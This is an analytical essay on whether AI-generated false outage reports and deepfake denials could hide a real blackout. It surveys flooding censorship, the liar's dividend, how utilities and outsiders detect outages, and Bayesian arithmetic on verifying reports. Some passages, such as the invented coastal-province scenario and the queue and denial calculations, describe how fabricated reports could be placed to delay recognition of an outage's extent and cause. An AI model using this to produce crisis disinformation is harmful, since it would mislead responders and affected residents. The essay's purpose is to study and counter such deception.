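# Could AI-generated false reports hide a real blackout?

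## What would it mean to hide a blackout behind false reports?

An outage is a loss of electricity, water, telephone or another networked service, and a blackout is a large loss of electricity. News of an outage comes partly from the meters and sensors that utilities run, and partly from people who call the utility, post on social media or file a report on an outage-tracking site. People can lie in any of these calls, posts or reports. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio and video, lets one person tell thousands of such lies in different voices and with matching pictures. Someone with this software might therefore leave witnesses free to speak and still try to stop the outside world from recognising a real blackout. Research on censorship by excess of information and on the denial of genuine evidence bears on whether this could work.

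In a hypothetical case, a transformer fails in a coastal province at six on a winter evening. The neighbouring lines overload and switch off, and 800,000 homes lose power. Residents film their streets and post the footage while their phones still work. Over the next half hour, several thousand accounts post that the power has also gone out in forty other cities, where it is still on. Each of these posts is a fabricated report, meaning a false claim, presented as a witness's account, that a service has failed in a particular place. A few hundred accounts posing as residents of the province post photographs of lit kitchens and ask why people are worried. Then a video spreads of a man who wears the grid company's jacket but has never worked there. He says that the network is running normally and that the pictures of dark streets are AI-made. The photographs and the video are false denials, which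 claim that a real outage is not happening or that genuine evidence of it is fake. Other accounts accept that the power is off but blame hackers, unpaid fuel bills, planned maintenance or a hostile neighbour. Some of them say the power will return within the hour, others in three weeks.

### Concealment by silence

A government that wanted to hide the same blackout by silence would cut the province's phone and internet links or arrest the people who filmed it. Governments use both methods against political news. *Rising repression meets global resistance* (2026), by the digital-rights organisation Access Now, lists at least 313 deliberate internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, some of which served to hide killings and other abuses. The political scientist Margaret Roberts described in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017) how Chinese courts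 had imprisoned journalists, activists and social media users with large followings for what they had said.

A communications shutdown is conspicuous, though, because it is itself an outage. Access Now can count shutdowns, so outsiders do notice them. In an interview with Henry Farrell, *China is weaponizing online distraction*, Roberts explained that when people see censorship, they learn that the government has something to hide, and this can draw them towards the forbidden material. She and William Hobbs found that when China suddenly blocked Instagram during protests in Hong Kong, people on the mainland downloaded VPNs, programs that get round such blocks, and the two researchers believe there were millions of downloads.

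The two methods also differ in who can use them. Cutting off a province requires control of its networks, and arresting its residents requires a police force. Posting false reports, as in the invented case, requires only accounts and a way to write the posts, so a foreign state, a small group or a piece of software could attempt it without legal authority over anyone.

### Flooding

Flooding, or censorship through noise, means hiding information by surrounding it with large amounts of other material instead of removing it. In *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?* (2017), the legal scholar Tim Wu explained why this can work. He argued that American free-speech law developed in the early twentieth century on the assumption that speakers were few, that listeners had time to hear them, and that the main danger was a government punishing speakers. The internet made speaking easy, and attention became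 scarce, as the economist Herbert Simon had predicted in 1971, because information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. A censor can therefore target listeners instead of speakers, by putting out enough material to drown out unwelcome speech or at least distort the context in which people encounter it. Wu also called this "reverse censorship". One of his examples resembles a flood of outage reports. In 2017, somebody used bots to impersonate more than 100,000 people in a public consultation held by the American telecommunications regulator.

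In her study of Chinese censorship, Roberts described three methods: fear, friction and flooding. Fear is the threat of punishment. Friction makes information slower or more expensive to reach, as a blocked website does. Flooding surrounds information with distracting material. She treated friction and flooding as a tax because the truth stays available, but finding it takes time and effort that most people usually won't put in.

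Her argument only partly fits a blackout. She and her co-authors measured a flood of about 448 million posts a year, which Chinese government workers wrote mostly to praise the country and change the subject. The accounts in the invented case instead post lies about the subject itself, so evidence that distraction works does not necessarily apply to them. The tax also deters people less when they badly want to know something. Surveys that Roberts cited indicate that many more people in China used VPNs in the days after the Tianjin explosion of 2015, and she concluded that governments may control information less well in a crisis because the public has more reason to search. A blackout is such a crisis for people whose own families are affected, but perhaps not for people three hundred kilometres away.

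The closest model to the invented case is the "firehose of falsehood", Paul and Matthews's name for Russian state propaganda in *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. In a talk summarised in RAND's *Beyond the Headlines* (2016), Christopher Paul listed its four features: high volume across many channels, speed and continuity, no commitment to the truth, and no commitment to consistency.

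The most important feature of these false reports is that they contradict each other. The forty invented outages exaggerate the blackout, while the photographs of lit kitchens deny it. This would hurt a liar who wanted the public to believe one particular story, but it does much less harm to one who wants people to settle on no story at all. Paul's example was the downing of the Malaysian airliner MH17 over Ukraine, after which propagandists put out many rival explanations and watched which of them caught on. He added that when most sources deserve suspicion, people discount the few good ones too. Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist whom Wu quoted, described where this leads in her work on Turkey, where people faced so much bad information that they gave up trying to find out what was true.

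Paul also argued that volume persuades people, and that people like themselves persuade them most. A flood of false reports can therefore cause two different errors. One person might read complaints from apparently ordinary people in forty towns, conclude that the whole country is dark, and start hoarding fuel. Another might spot a few fakes, dismiss every report, conclude that nothing has happened anywhere, and send no help to the province.

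### The liar's dividend

The fake spokesman's video is a deepfake, meaning audio, video or an image that AI has made or altered to show something that did not happen. The word first referred to pornography with celebrities' faces put in. *Deep Fakes*, by two American law professors, Chesney and Citron (2019), widened it to cover all highly realistic digital falsification of images, video and audio. Most of the harms in their survey come from people believing a fake, but the last comes from people doubting real evidence. Because people know that convincing fakes exist, a liar can pass real evidence off as fake, an advantage Chesney and Citron named the liar's dividend.

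Chesney and Citron start from the observation that some of the most dangerous lies are denials. A liar can support a denial with a fake that appears to contradict the accusation, but an expert may expose it. He can also simply call the genuine recording a deepfake. How well this works depends on what the audience already thinks about recordings. Footage of a dark city used to be strong evidence because few people had the skill and time to fake it. Once viewers know that anyone can produce such footage in a minute, a liar can plausibly say it is fake. Perversely, the liar's dividend grows with the success of public education about deepfakes, because a warning to distrust fakes doesn't help people tell which recordings are real. They expected motivated reasoning to add to this, since people who would rather not believe a piece of evidence gain a respectable excuse.

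The invented spokesman does both things at once, being himself a fake who calls the real footage fake.

It is less clear how far the argument about scandals applies to blackouts. Chesney and Citron had in mind a person dodging responsibility for something said or done, often with a single recording as the evidence, whereas a blackout has witnesses in every home it affects. An essay from the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, argues that when a politician falsely claims "deepfake", evidence against the claim is easy to find if the event had many eyewitnesses, and that the liar does better when only one or a few people captured the moment. The first experiments suggest another limit. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) reported that such denials helped politicians against written reports of a scandal but mostly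 not against video.

The Brennan Center essay also distinguishes direct denials, which claim that a particular recording was made by AI, from indirect ones, such as a remark that nobody can know what to trust these days. Indirect denials may work better for hiding a blackout because they make no claim about the province that witnesses there could refute.

In emergencies, the liar's dividend may arise even when nobody is lying. In *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications*, Beaty (2025) applied the idea to disaster warnings, arguing that people who know about fakes may hesitate when a genuine alert arrives. He described the evening of 29 July 2025, when tsunami alerts went out around the Pacific. AI-generated videos of giant waves spread within minutes, and Grok, the chatbot built into the social media site X, wrongly told users that the alerts were no longer in force. Nothing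 in Beaty's account suggests that anyone intended this false denial.

### Four facts and three audiences

Saying that noise "hid" the blackout in the province could mean any of twelve things, because there are four facts to hide and three audiences to hide them from. The facts are the outage's occurrence (that it is happening), extent (how far it reaches), cause (why it happened) and duration (how long it will last). The audiences are people inside the area, people outside it, and the operators and authorities who have to respond. An hour into the invented case, the twelve combinations stand roughly as follows.

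| | People inside the province | People outside it | Operators and authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Occurrence** | Know it from their own dark rooms | Have to choose between the footage and the denials | Operators see demand on their network collapse; a minister may know only what they pass on |
| **Extent** | See their own street and guess at the rest | See reports from forty-one places, of which one is really dark | Operators know their own network but must ask other companies about the forty cities |
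| **Cause** | Have only rumours | Have only rumours | Have a failed transformer to find and a story about hackers to rule out |
| **Duration** | Plan the night around whichever estimate they believe | Care mainly if they have family or business there | Cannot say until they know the cause |

Fooling one audience about one fact does not mean fooling other audiences or hiding other facts. If the fake spokesman convinces every viewer outside the province that there is no blackout, he has fooled people who can do little about it, while the engineers, who never needed the video to know, are already sending out crews. If the authorities believe the story about hackers, everybody still knows that the power is off, but the story may do more damage than the spokesman did, because engineers who suspect an intruder may delay reconnecting equipment that works perfectly. Residents, though the hardest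 to fool about whether the power is off, are among the easiest to fool about everything else, particularly once their phones die.

People can spread false reports about the cause of a disaster without denying that it happened, as they did after floods killed more than 1,000 people in Nepal and Tibet in August 2026. Officials attributed the floods to the collapse of a glacier. The Journal's *Debunked* (2026) reported that computer-generated clips of bursting dams then circulated as proof that somebody had caused the disaster deliberately or that engineers had built the dams badly. One post, which showed a military jet flying over a dam just before it exploded, drew more than 2.1 million views.

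In May 2025, during a standoff between India and Pakistan, presenters on a Pakistani news programme announced that hackers had taken down 70% of India's power grid. The Indian government called the claim fake, and NewsX's *‘Hacking Through Fake News’* (2025) reports that Indian users joked about it, with one claiming to be posting by lantern light. People in India could check whether their own lights worked, while viewers in Pakistan had to rely on what others told them. The same difference would apply if false reports were hiding a real blackout instead of inventing one.

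### A strong claim and a weak one

The idea that false reports could hide a blackout therefore comes in two versions.

The strong claim is that a society could fail to notice a blackout. For that to happen, the false reports must keep nearly everyone who matters from recognizing that it occurred. Outsiders must disbelieve the real footage or fail to pick it out from the rest. Grid operators must miss the failure on their own instruments or fail to convince anyone else of it. Residents will know that their own power is out, but no trusted report of this can reach anyone who could act on it. If any of these conditions fails early, the blackout will be discovered.

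The weak claim is that a society would notice the blackout but misjudge its extent or cause for hours or days. False reports could achieve this much more easily, since confusing one group of decision-makers about one fact can be enough. For example, the governor of the next province may be certain that the coast has lost power but still keep his spare generators at home because he believes his own cities are about to lose power too.

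A useful measure for the weak claim is the recognition delay, the time from the start of an outage until the people who must act know enough about its occurrence, extent and cause to do so. Some delay would exist even without false reports, because the engineers in the province would still have to find the broken transformer. If that would have taken them two hours on a quiet evening but took five because they also had to rule out the hackers story, the false reports added three hours.

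## How does anyone find out that the power is off?

In the invented province, the recognition delay begins at six o'clock, when the transformer fails. Engineers in the grid company's control room see the failure on their screens within seconds. A few minutes later, customers start calling and the first footage goes online at about the same time. Satellites that photograph city lights do not pass over until after midnight. A liar who wants to fool one audience only has to defeat the channels that audience uses.

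Witness channels are sources of outage information that depend on people's reports, which can be fabricated. They include calls, posts and crowdsourced outage sites. Telemetry consists of measurements that meters, sensors and network probes send automatically, so fabricated posts don't change it. An attacker can corrupt telemetry too, but must break into the equipment or the network that carries its signals, which takes different skills from writing posts.

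| Channel | What it measures | Rough delay | Geographical detail | How it fails | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer calls (witness) | A customer's word that the supply has failed | Minutes, longer at night | One address | Most customers never call; false calls; jammed lines | The utility |
| Social media posts (witness) | What people write and film | Minutes | Often none | Missing locations; fabricated reports | Anyone |
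| Crowdsourced sites (witness) | Number of complaints against the usual number | Minutes | Rough maps | Users blame the wrong company; fabricated reports | Anyone |
| Control-room sensors (telemetry) | Voltage, current and power flow | Seconds | A line or substation | Few sensors on local networks; intruders | The grid operator |
| Smart meters (telemetry) | Loss of supply at the meter | About four minutes under British rules | One address | Lost messages; false alarms | The utility |
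| Utilities' outage maps (mixed) | The utility's own count of customers without power | Often about 15 minutes | A district or county | Missing utilities; websites that fail in a crisis | Anyone |
| Grid frequency (telemetry) | The balance of supply and demand | Seconds | The whole connected grid | Small outages do not show | Anyone with a sensor |
| Internet measurement (telemetry) | Traffic and reachable addresses | Minutes | A country, region or sometimes a city | Networks also fail for other reasons | Anyone |
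| Night-light satellites (telemetry) | Light from the ground | Until the next clear night | About 500 metres | Cloud; daylight | Anyone |

### Calls and the software that sorts them

Electricity leaves power stations over a high-voltage transmission network and reaches homes through a lower-voltage distribution network. Operators monitor the transmission network continuously, but according to *Strategic Electric Distribution Network Sensing via Spectral Bandits* (2024), they lack the same real-time view of distribution networks. If a fallen branch cuts power to one street, the outage may not show up in any control room, and many utilities still learn about such outages from telephone calls.

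A single call is weak evidence of a blackout, since the caller may only have a tripped switch at home. Utilities therefore feed calls into an outage management system, software that maps the equipment supplying each customer. It traces each caller's supply back towards the substation, finds the fuse, switch or transformer that the callers share, and predicts that this device has failed. It then counts everyone supplied through that device as without power. Without this inference the utility would badly undercount the customers affected, because fewer than 20% of them report an outage, according to *Smart Meters Can Reduce Power Outages and Restoration Time* from NEMA, an American association of electrical manufacturers. The rest are away from home or assume that a neighbour has already called.

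False calls could trigger the same inference. If somebody placed fifteen convincing calls about homes served by one transformer, the software would predict a failure there, and a utility without smart meters would have to send a crew to look. A utility with smart meters can ping them, or send each a short message and wait for an answer. Electric Energy Online, a trade publication, describes software that pings the meters of all customers served by a suspect device before it dispatches a crew. The ping is an independent check, meaning that it tests a report against a source that whoever makes the false reports does not control.

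### Control rooms and smart meters

On the transmission network, a fault in one place can disturb equipment hundreds of kilometres away. Operators therefore need measurements timed by a common clock to reconstruct the state of the whole grid at one instant. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) lists poor awareness and unreliable measurements among the causes of several major blackouts, especially in North America.

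Attackers can also stop a control room from seeing the state of the grid. *Consistent and Compatible Modelling of Cyber Intrusions and Incident Response* (2025) reports that intruders in the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid disabled the devices that connected remote substations and erased the operators' control screens, while a flood of telephone calls disrupted communications. So telemetry can fail against a determined intruder. But the intruders needed long reconnaissance and access to the company's network, which a person who only writes posts does not have.

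Closer to homes, the most useful telemetry is the "last gasp", a message that a smart meter sends as it loses power. Some of these messages get lost, but NEMA says enough usually arrive for the utility to work out which customers are affected. In Britain, the company that runs the meter network must alert the local network operator when an outage lasts longer than three minutes, and Ofgem (2026), the British energy regulator, gives the deadline as 60 seconds after that. The wait avoids many alerts about brief outages, because networks often restore power automatically within three minutes.

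Ofgem's *Smart Energy Code (SEC) Modification Proposal (MP) 096* (2022) recorded that the meter network could not meet the 60-second deadline. Much of the equipment used older mobile technology, and in the north it used long-range radio, which may slow down as the number of meters grows. Ofgem judged that replacing all this would cost too much, and let the company agree easier targets until newer 4G equipment arrived. Many homes also have no smart meter. By the end of September 2025, smart or advanced meters made up 70% of the meters in Great Britain, according to Ofgem's *Decision on the introduction of smart meter Guaranteed Standards of Performance* (2026).

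Smart meters also send false outage alerts. An engineer replacing a meter can set one off, as can a faulty meter, and Ofgem accepts that network operators may be unable to tell remotely whether an alert is genuine. Its guidance treats an alert from a single home as probably not a loss of supply, and one operator told Ofgem that it does not contact every customer whose meter sends one. A hundred simultaneous alerts from one neighbourhood are much stronger evidence, because a hundred meters are unlikely to malfunction together. According to another article in Electric Energy Online, false positives can obscure real outages and make utilities less willing to trust their meters. Control rooms therefore have some false alerts to deal with even on a quiet day, but a flood of social media posts would not add to them.

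A utility may also own meters that its outage software cannot use. In a survey described in the EPRI Journal, the magazine of an American power research institute, the obstacle utilities named most often was poor integration between smart meters and other systems, including outage management. Faster detection also has a limited effect on how long outages last. Researchers whose work MIT Sloan summarised found that outages in Texas became 5.5% shorter after smart meters arrived, while their number did not change. I think this suggests that repairs take up more of an outage than detection does, but not much more than that.

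### What outsiders can check

Meter data and control-room measurements stay inside the company, so the public mostly relies on the outage map the utility chooses to publish. In the United States, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's EAGLE-I system copies figures from these maps on utilities' websites every 15 minutes and estimates how many customers in each county have no power, according to *Quantifying Power Systems Resilience Using Statistical Analysis and Bayesian Learning* (2025). EAGLE-I covers about 98% of customers in Florida and Illinois, but several rural counties have gaps. It doesn't show where in a county the outages are. The utilities' own records, which *Extracting resilience events from utility outage data* (2025) used for Massachusetts, give the exact time and place of each outage.

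EAGLE-I is least reliable during large blackouts. *Operational early warning of thunderstorm-driven power outages from open data* (2025) reports gaps during major events, when connections to the utilities' websites time out, and cautions that a zero may mean missing data rather than no outages. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) did find that EAGLE-I's peak outage figure for Harris County, Texas, during Hurricane Beryl was consistent with the utility's own report that about 88% of customers had lost power. But this is a fairly weak test of its accuracy, because EAGLE-I takes its figures from utilities and would repeat a utility's understatement of an outage.

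Outsiders can check for a large blackout without relying on the utility by measuring the grid's frequency. Alternating current cycles at a steady rate, 50 times per second in Europe, and the frequency is nearly the same at every socket on a connected grid. It falls when power stations drop out and rises when demand drops. If 800,000 homes suddenly lost power, the frequency would probably rise within seconds, and a sensor in a distant city could record the change. The reading would show that something large had happened, but not where or why. An outage in a single town would be too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

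Internet measurement gives a better idea of where an outage is. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) describes three signals combined by IODA, a public monitoring project at Georgia Tech. IODA tracks the announcements that networks exchange about which addresses they can reach. It sends probes to addresses and waits for replies. It also monitors the stray traffic that misconfigured and infected machines constantly send, which stops when the machines lose power or their connection.

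The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 tested such systems on a large scale. The power failed at 10:34 UTC, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, published *How the April 28, 2025, power outage in Portugal and Spain impacted* (2025) the same day. *Sin Luz, Sin Internet* (Belson, 2025) reported that Spanish traffic through Cloudflare fell by 66% in the first 30 minutes. According to the Internet Society, Portuguese traffic fell to about 90% below the previous week's level, IODA recorded similar trends in both countries, and Cloudflare could separate Lisbon and Porto from the rest. Anyone abroad who doubted footage of the blackout could have checked this traffic data.

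Mobile phone service failed more slowly. *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, reports that the share of Portuguese users with no service rose from below 0.1% to over 10% within two hours, and passed a third late that evening. Backup batteries at phone masts probably account for much of the delay. Anyone who judged the blackout by lost phone signals would have badly underestimated it in the first hour, though the batteries also gave witnesses time to post about it online.

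An internet failure does not prove a power failure. Networks in parts of Morocco went down on the day of the Iberian blackout although Morocco had no similar power cut, as an analyst from the measurement company Ookla explained in Communications Daily's *Iberian Power Outage Shows How Interconnected Networks Are* (2025). Hohlfeld's *When the Lights Went Out* describes a study that found a second, previously unreported power failure inside a large data centre shortly afterwards, which disrupted global internet routing more than the blackout did. *SPARC* (2026) argues more generally that internet researchers detect failures at the exchanges where networks meet without seeing the grid event behind them. Internet data can therefore show that a region's traffic has fallen, but someone still has to find out why. For deliberate shutdowns, the Internet Society's *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology*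 does this by checking a fall in traffic against press reports, official orders and the first-hand experience of local partners.

Researchers can narrow the gap by choosing addresses that go offline mainly when the power fails. Bayat and Mahajan (2019), in *Down for Failure*, used fixed home connections, which are nearly always on and rarely have backup batteries. They scored each address by how closely its availability followed the power supply in its region, then monitored the best ones. Using data from outages during Hurricane Florence, they could track power failures by state and by county, in both sparsely and densely populated areas. Catching more outages this way also produces more false alarms. They offer the method as a complement to other ways of detecting outages.

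Detecting outages faster also makes the results somewhat less certain. The developers of Trinocular, a probing method that many outage detectors use, compared its original version, which processes data in batches, with one that works in near real time. The Internet Society reports that in 16% of cases, only one version was confident enough to give an answer.

Satellites are slower but hard to interfere with. NASA's Black Marble images record light from the ground each night, in squares of about 500 metres. *Multimodal Power Outage Prediction for Rapid Disaster Response and Resource Allocation* (2024) turns them into a measure of an outage by dividing the light on a given night by the average of the last three monthly images:

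percent of normal = 100 × (light tonight ÷ usual light)

A district that usually gives off 50 units of light and now gives off 10 would score 20%. *GeoOutageKG* (2025) paired such images with EAGLE-I records for Florida hurricanes, and the GSMA article describes earlier work in Spain in which satellite images and lost phone service followed the same pattern. Cloud is the main problem. *Assessment of sky brightness in central Portugal* (2026) also notes that the images available soonest lack the full corrections for cloud and moonlight, and that scientific work should use later versions. In the invented province, if the first night were clear, there would be an image more than six hours after the failure. If a storm had caused the failure, its clouds might well hide the province for days.

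### Posts and Downdetector

None of these measurements shows what is happening on a particular street, so outsiders turn back to witnesses. Researchers have tried for years to detect blackouts automatically from social media. One early classifier of tweets had a relatively high error rate, according to *A survey on the development status and application prospects of knowledge graph* (2022). *Multi-Stakeholder Disaster Insights from Social Media Using Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a more recent pipeline, in which language models sort posts by place, topic and tone and then write reports for responders. Language models can help with the volume of posts, but they can't extract a location that a post doesn't include. In the two collections of disaster posts in *DisImpact* (2026), only 31% and 18% of relevant posts had a location in their metadata, while 21% and 42% had one in their text.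 A fabricated report can also easily include a location in its text.

Crowdsourced sites avoid some of this difficulty by counting complaints instead of reading them closely. The best known is Downdetector. Tom Sanders, a former journalist, and Sander van der Graaf founded it in the Netherlands to help reporters covering internet companies. The Daily Swig, a security news site, quotes Downdetector's managers on why a company should not rely only on its own instruments. A fault in the connection between a bank and a telephone company once locked out the telephone company's customers while the bank's logs showed nothing wrong.

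Downdetector takes reports from its own websites and collects signs of trouble from social media and other sources. An article from the GSMA says that the site validates and analyses these in real time, and confirms an incident when their number rises well above the usual level for that service. It compares each service with its own usual level because people complain about large services all day. Five complaints in 15 minutes might be alarming for a small bank but normal for Facebook. This method can be very fast. When Facebook's services failed on 4 October 2021, Downdetector automatically published a notice, and the technology chief of its parent company described an "almost instantaneous signal" in a report carried by Slashdot.

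Downdetector can also fail along with the services it monitors. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare degraded Downdetector's pages and data feeds, according to the company notice that IsDown (2025) reproduces.

### Blaming the wrong company

Complaint counts show that people are having trouble, but users decide which company to complain about. On 21 October 2016, attackers overwhelmed Dyn, a company whose servers translated website names into network addresses, and many American sites became unreachable. Fierce Network's *Level 3 takes brunt of user ire* (2016) reports that Downdetector, which counts user complaints, showed a large outage at Level 3, a long-distance internet carrier. Level 3 said its network was operating normally and the reports were inaccurate.

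A similar mistake followed on 15 June 2020, when T-Mobile's network failed across the United States. The FCC (2020), the American telecommunications regulator, later estimated that at least 41% of calls on the network failed during the outage, which lasted more than twelve hours. Fierce Network's *At least 41% of calls failed during T-Mobile's June network outage* explains that customers of other companies could not reach people on T-Mobile. Some evidently blamed their own provider. Fox Business' *Verizon says network is fine, no DDoS attacks* quotes Verizon's complaint that Downdetector was "falsely reporting Verizon network issues". Downdetector answered that most of the reports concerned T-Mobile, with a peak of 113,980. A rumour spread on Twitter that the networks were under attack, and a member of Congress repeated it as fact, but T-Mobile described the problem as a routing issue.

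The dispute over Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to much of the internet, dates from 29 October 2025, a week after a real and very large AWS outage. *Amazon Denies That AWS Just Went Down Again After Mass Layoffs* (Wilkins, 2025) reproduces a Downdetector chart with 6,025 reports about AWS against a baseline of 8. Amazon said all AWS services were operating normally and pointed to another provider. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, was indeed failing, and The National's *Internet outages on Microsoft platforms as AWS denies disruption* (2025) gives about 20,000 reports for Microsoft's services. Microsoft suspected an accidental configuration change, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Azure Outage Cause 'Suspected'* (2025). That article's headline also reported serious trouble at AWS.

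Amazon's denial of an outage was true, but readers had little reason to believe it because Amazon had the most to lose. Tom's Guide covered the dispute in *AWS is disputing the outage, but users disagree* (2025) and later concluded that AWS had not been at fault. Azure had failed, which disrupted services that used both companies. The confirmed fault at Azure settled the dispute, but for the first hour a false denial from Amazon would have looked much the same.

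Scott Petty, then technology chief at the mobile operator Vodafone UK, made the same complaint in *Why Downdetector is not the perfect detective* (Petty, 2020). He said that since that year's lockdown began, the media had reported three failures of Vodafone's network that never happened. In April 2020 Downdetector showed trouble at nearly every mobile operator, game and video service at once, and Vodafone's engineers traced it to one cable company's network. Petty had an interest in criticising Downdetector, and so does ThousandEyes, whose *Internet Outages Map FAQs* promotes a rival map that uses automatic probes. But both plausibly explain the errors by noting that users can report what has stopped working for them and usually cannot see what caused it.

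In the cases where someone found the cause, then, the crowd had noticed a real failure but misidentified whose equipment had failed. Electricity customers may make this mistake less often, since one local company usually supplies the whole street. But they are no better able to tell whether the fault is in a nearby cable, a distant power station or a hacked control room.

These were also honest mistakes, and each began with a real failure that gave people a reason to complain, but reports can be fabricated when nothing has failed. A jump from 8 complaints to 6,000 looks the same on the chart whether it comes from 6,000 annoyed customers or from one person with 6,000 accounts, so the site's defence against invented outages depends on how well it validates reports before counting them.

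## How far can false reports hide true ones?

Suppose this validation fails completely, so that a fabricated spike of complaints looks exactly like a real one. An invented example gives a rough idea of how much harder real outages would then be to find. In a country of 500 districts, the power is off in 10. Residents of those 10 complain, so each district shows a spike on the outage site's charts. A liar then creates equal spikes in 190 districts that still have power.

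Before the liar started, every spike marked a dark district. If K is the number of dark districts with a spike and F is the number of fabricated spikes, then afterwards:

chance that a spike is real = K ÷ (K + F) = 10 ÷ 200 = 5%

The first fakes do the most damage. Ten of them cut the chance that a spike comes from a dark district from 100% to 50%. Once there are 190, adding 300 more, enough to cover every lit district, lowers the chance only from 5% to 2%. A district picked at random also has a 2% chance of being dark, since 10 of the 500 are, so an observer is then no better or worse off than if nobody had reported anything.

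Some public services already deal with this high a proportion of false reports. In the United States, between 94% and 98% of burglar alarm calls to the police are false, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Problem of False Burglar Alarms*. The City of Seattle's *Alarm System Monitoring* reports about 13,000 such calls there in 2023, fewer than 4% of which had a confirmed link to a crime. Most of the false alarms were accidents, not attempts to deceive the police. People typed the wrong code, or a pet or a helium balloon set off the motion detector.

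### What one check is worth

An independent check, such as pinging a few smart meters or calling a district's hospital, could be added to the reports. In this example, the check correctly identifies 95% of dark districts and wrongly marks 1% of lit ones as dark.

The easiest way to combine the check with the spike is to use odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. Among the 200 districts with spikes, 10 are dark and 190 are lit, so the odds that any one of them is dark are 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio of a result is the number of times more often it turns up in dark districts than in lit ones. For the result "dark" it is 95% ÷ 1%, or 95. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then needs only a multiplication:

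new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = (1 ÷ 19) × 95 = 5

Odds of 5 to 1 are a chance of about 83%. Counting districts gives the same figure. One round of checks would flag, on average, 9.5 of the 10 dark districts and 1.9 of the 190 lit ones, so about 83% of the 11.4 flagged districts would be dark. If a second independent check also gives "dark", the odds rise to 5 × 95, or 475 to 1, which is about 99.8%. If the first check gives "lit" instead, the chance that the district is dark falls from 5% to about 0.3%.

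*Likelihood ratios*, a guide for doctors, explains that a test's likelihood ratios do not change when the condition becomes rarer. More fabricated reports therefore lower the odds that a report is true before it is checked, but they do not weaken the check itself.

| Fabricated spikes | Chance that a spike is real | After one "dark" result | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 99% | 99.99% |
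| 90 | 10% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 190 | 5% | 83% | 99.8% |
| 490 (every lit district) | 2% | 66% | 99.5% |

Balayla (2022), in *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, worked out how many positive results a doctor needs to reach a chosen level of certainty. His formula amounts to:

number of positive results = ln(target odds ÷ starting odds) ÷ ln(likelihood ratio)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With a ratio of 95, going from odds of 1 to 19 to odds of 99 to 1 takes 1.66 positive results, which means two in practice. Because of the logarithm, a liar would have to multiply his fakes by 95 to make the checker need one more positive result for each real outage.

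### Two hundred districts in a queue

The liar does better by using up the checkers' time. Suppose a team can check 20 districts an hour, takes the 200 in random order, and, to keep the sums simple, never makes a mistake. The 10 dark districts divide the 190 lit ones into 11 stretches: one before the first dark district, one after the last, and nine in between. In a random order these stretches have the same average length, about 17 districts. With N districts in the queue, K of them dark, the averages are:

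checks until the first dark district = (N + 1) ÷ (K + 1) = 201 ÷ 11 ≈ 18

checks until the last dark district = K × (N + 1) ÷ (K + 1) = 2,010 ÷ 11 ≈ 183

The team finds its first dark district after about 55 minutes and its last after about 9 hours. Without the fakes, it would have found them after 3 minutes and half an hour. The team cannot know that the tenth dark district is the last, so it has to work through the whole queue, which takes 10 hours.

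It is therefore easier to confirm that there is a blackout than to find out how far it extends. Finding one dark district proves that there is an outage somewhere, but listing every dark district requires checking nearly every false report. A minister can know within the hour whether to call the emergency committee, but may have to wait until the next morning to know where to send ten generators, or may send some of them to places that still have power.

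The 55 minutes is only an average. There is about a one in three chance that the first hour's 20 checks find only fake reports, and a one in ten chance that the first two hours of checks do. Mistakes are also a bigger problem when the team is working out how far a blackout extends than when it is establishing that one occurred. With the imperfect check described earlier, repeating the test on the 11 or so flagged districts would add only about half an hour. But there is a 40% chance that the team has wrongly cleared at least one dark district, and finding it could mean rechecking the 189 or so districts that were not flagged.

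Fake reports hide a small outage better than a large one, although people would usually have most reason to hide a large one. If 100 districts were dark instead of 10, with the same 190 fakes, the team would find the first dark district in about 9 minutes. If all 500 were dark, there would be no lit district left to fake an outage in.

Assuming that engineers check districts in random order is pessimistic, because neighbouring districts often share a substation. Engineers who found one dark district would check the ones around it next. A liar who expected this could place false reports next to the real outages, but he would need to know where those were.

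How far false reports can hide true ones depends most on how long each check takes. Emergency telephone services receive huge numbers of useless calls and still function. The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)575* (2024) puts the share of false calls in Portugal at 72%, counting any call that led to no help or intervention, yet 22 EU countries reported average answering times of 10 seconds or less. In Malta, operators passed on 96,416 genuine calls out of 384,468, about a quarter, according to Malta Daily's *Over 384,000 Emergency 112 Calls Were Made In 2025*. These services can hire for a load they see every year, and an operator can probably dismiss many false calls quickly. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing estimates that a false burglar alarm takes about 20 minutes, usually for two police officers. If one repair crew took that long to check each district, it would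 need about 67 hours to check 200 districts.

### A thousand witnesses who are one person

The liar can also post false denials about the dark districts. Suppose a single check has raised the chance of an outage in one of them to 83%, and a thousand accounts claiming to belong to residents then post that their lights are on. If honest residents would write this 90% of the time in a lit district and 10% of the time in a dark one, perhaps because their own street still has power, each denial divides the odds of an outage by 9. One denial would lower the chance from 83% to 36%, a second would lower it to 6%, and a thousand would seem to rule out an outage.

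This multiplication is valid only if the thousand people each looked at their own lights and wrote without copying one another. If one person wrote all the posts, they count as one denial at most. One denial lowers the chance of an outage to 36%, and another positive check raises it to 98%. If the writer would have denied the outage whether or not it was real, the posts have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the chance stays at 83%.

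Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources with related errors is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones, and that this number is often remarkably small. In the simplest case, where the errors of any two sources have the same correlation r, n sources are worth:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

A thousand reports with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent reports, and with a correlation of 1 they provide only as much as one. The same applies to honest people, so five hundred residents who repeat what a neighbour told them add very little to the neighbour's report.

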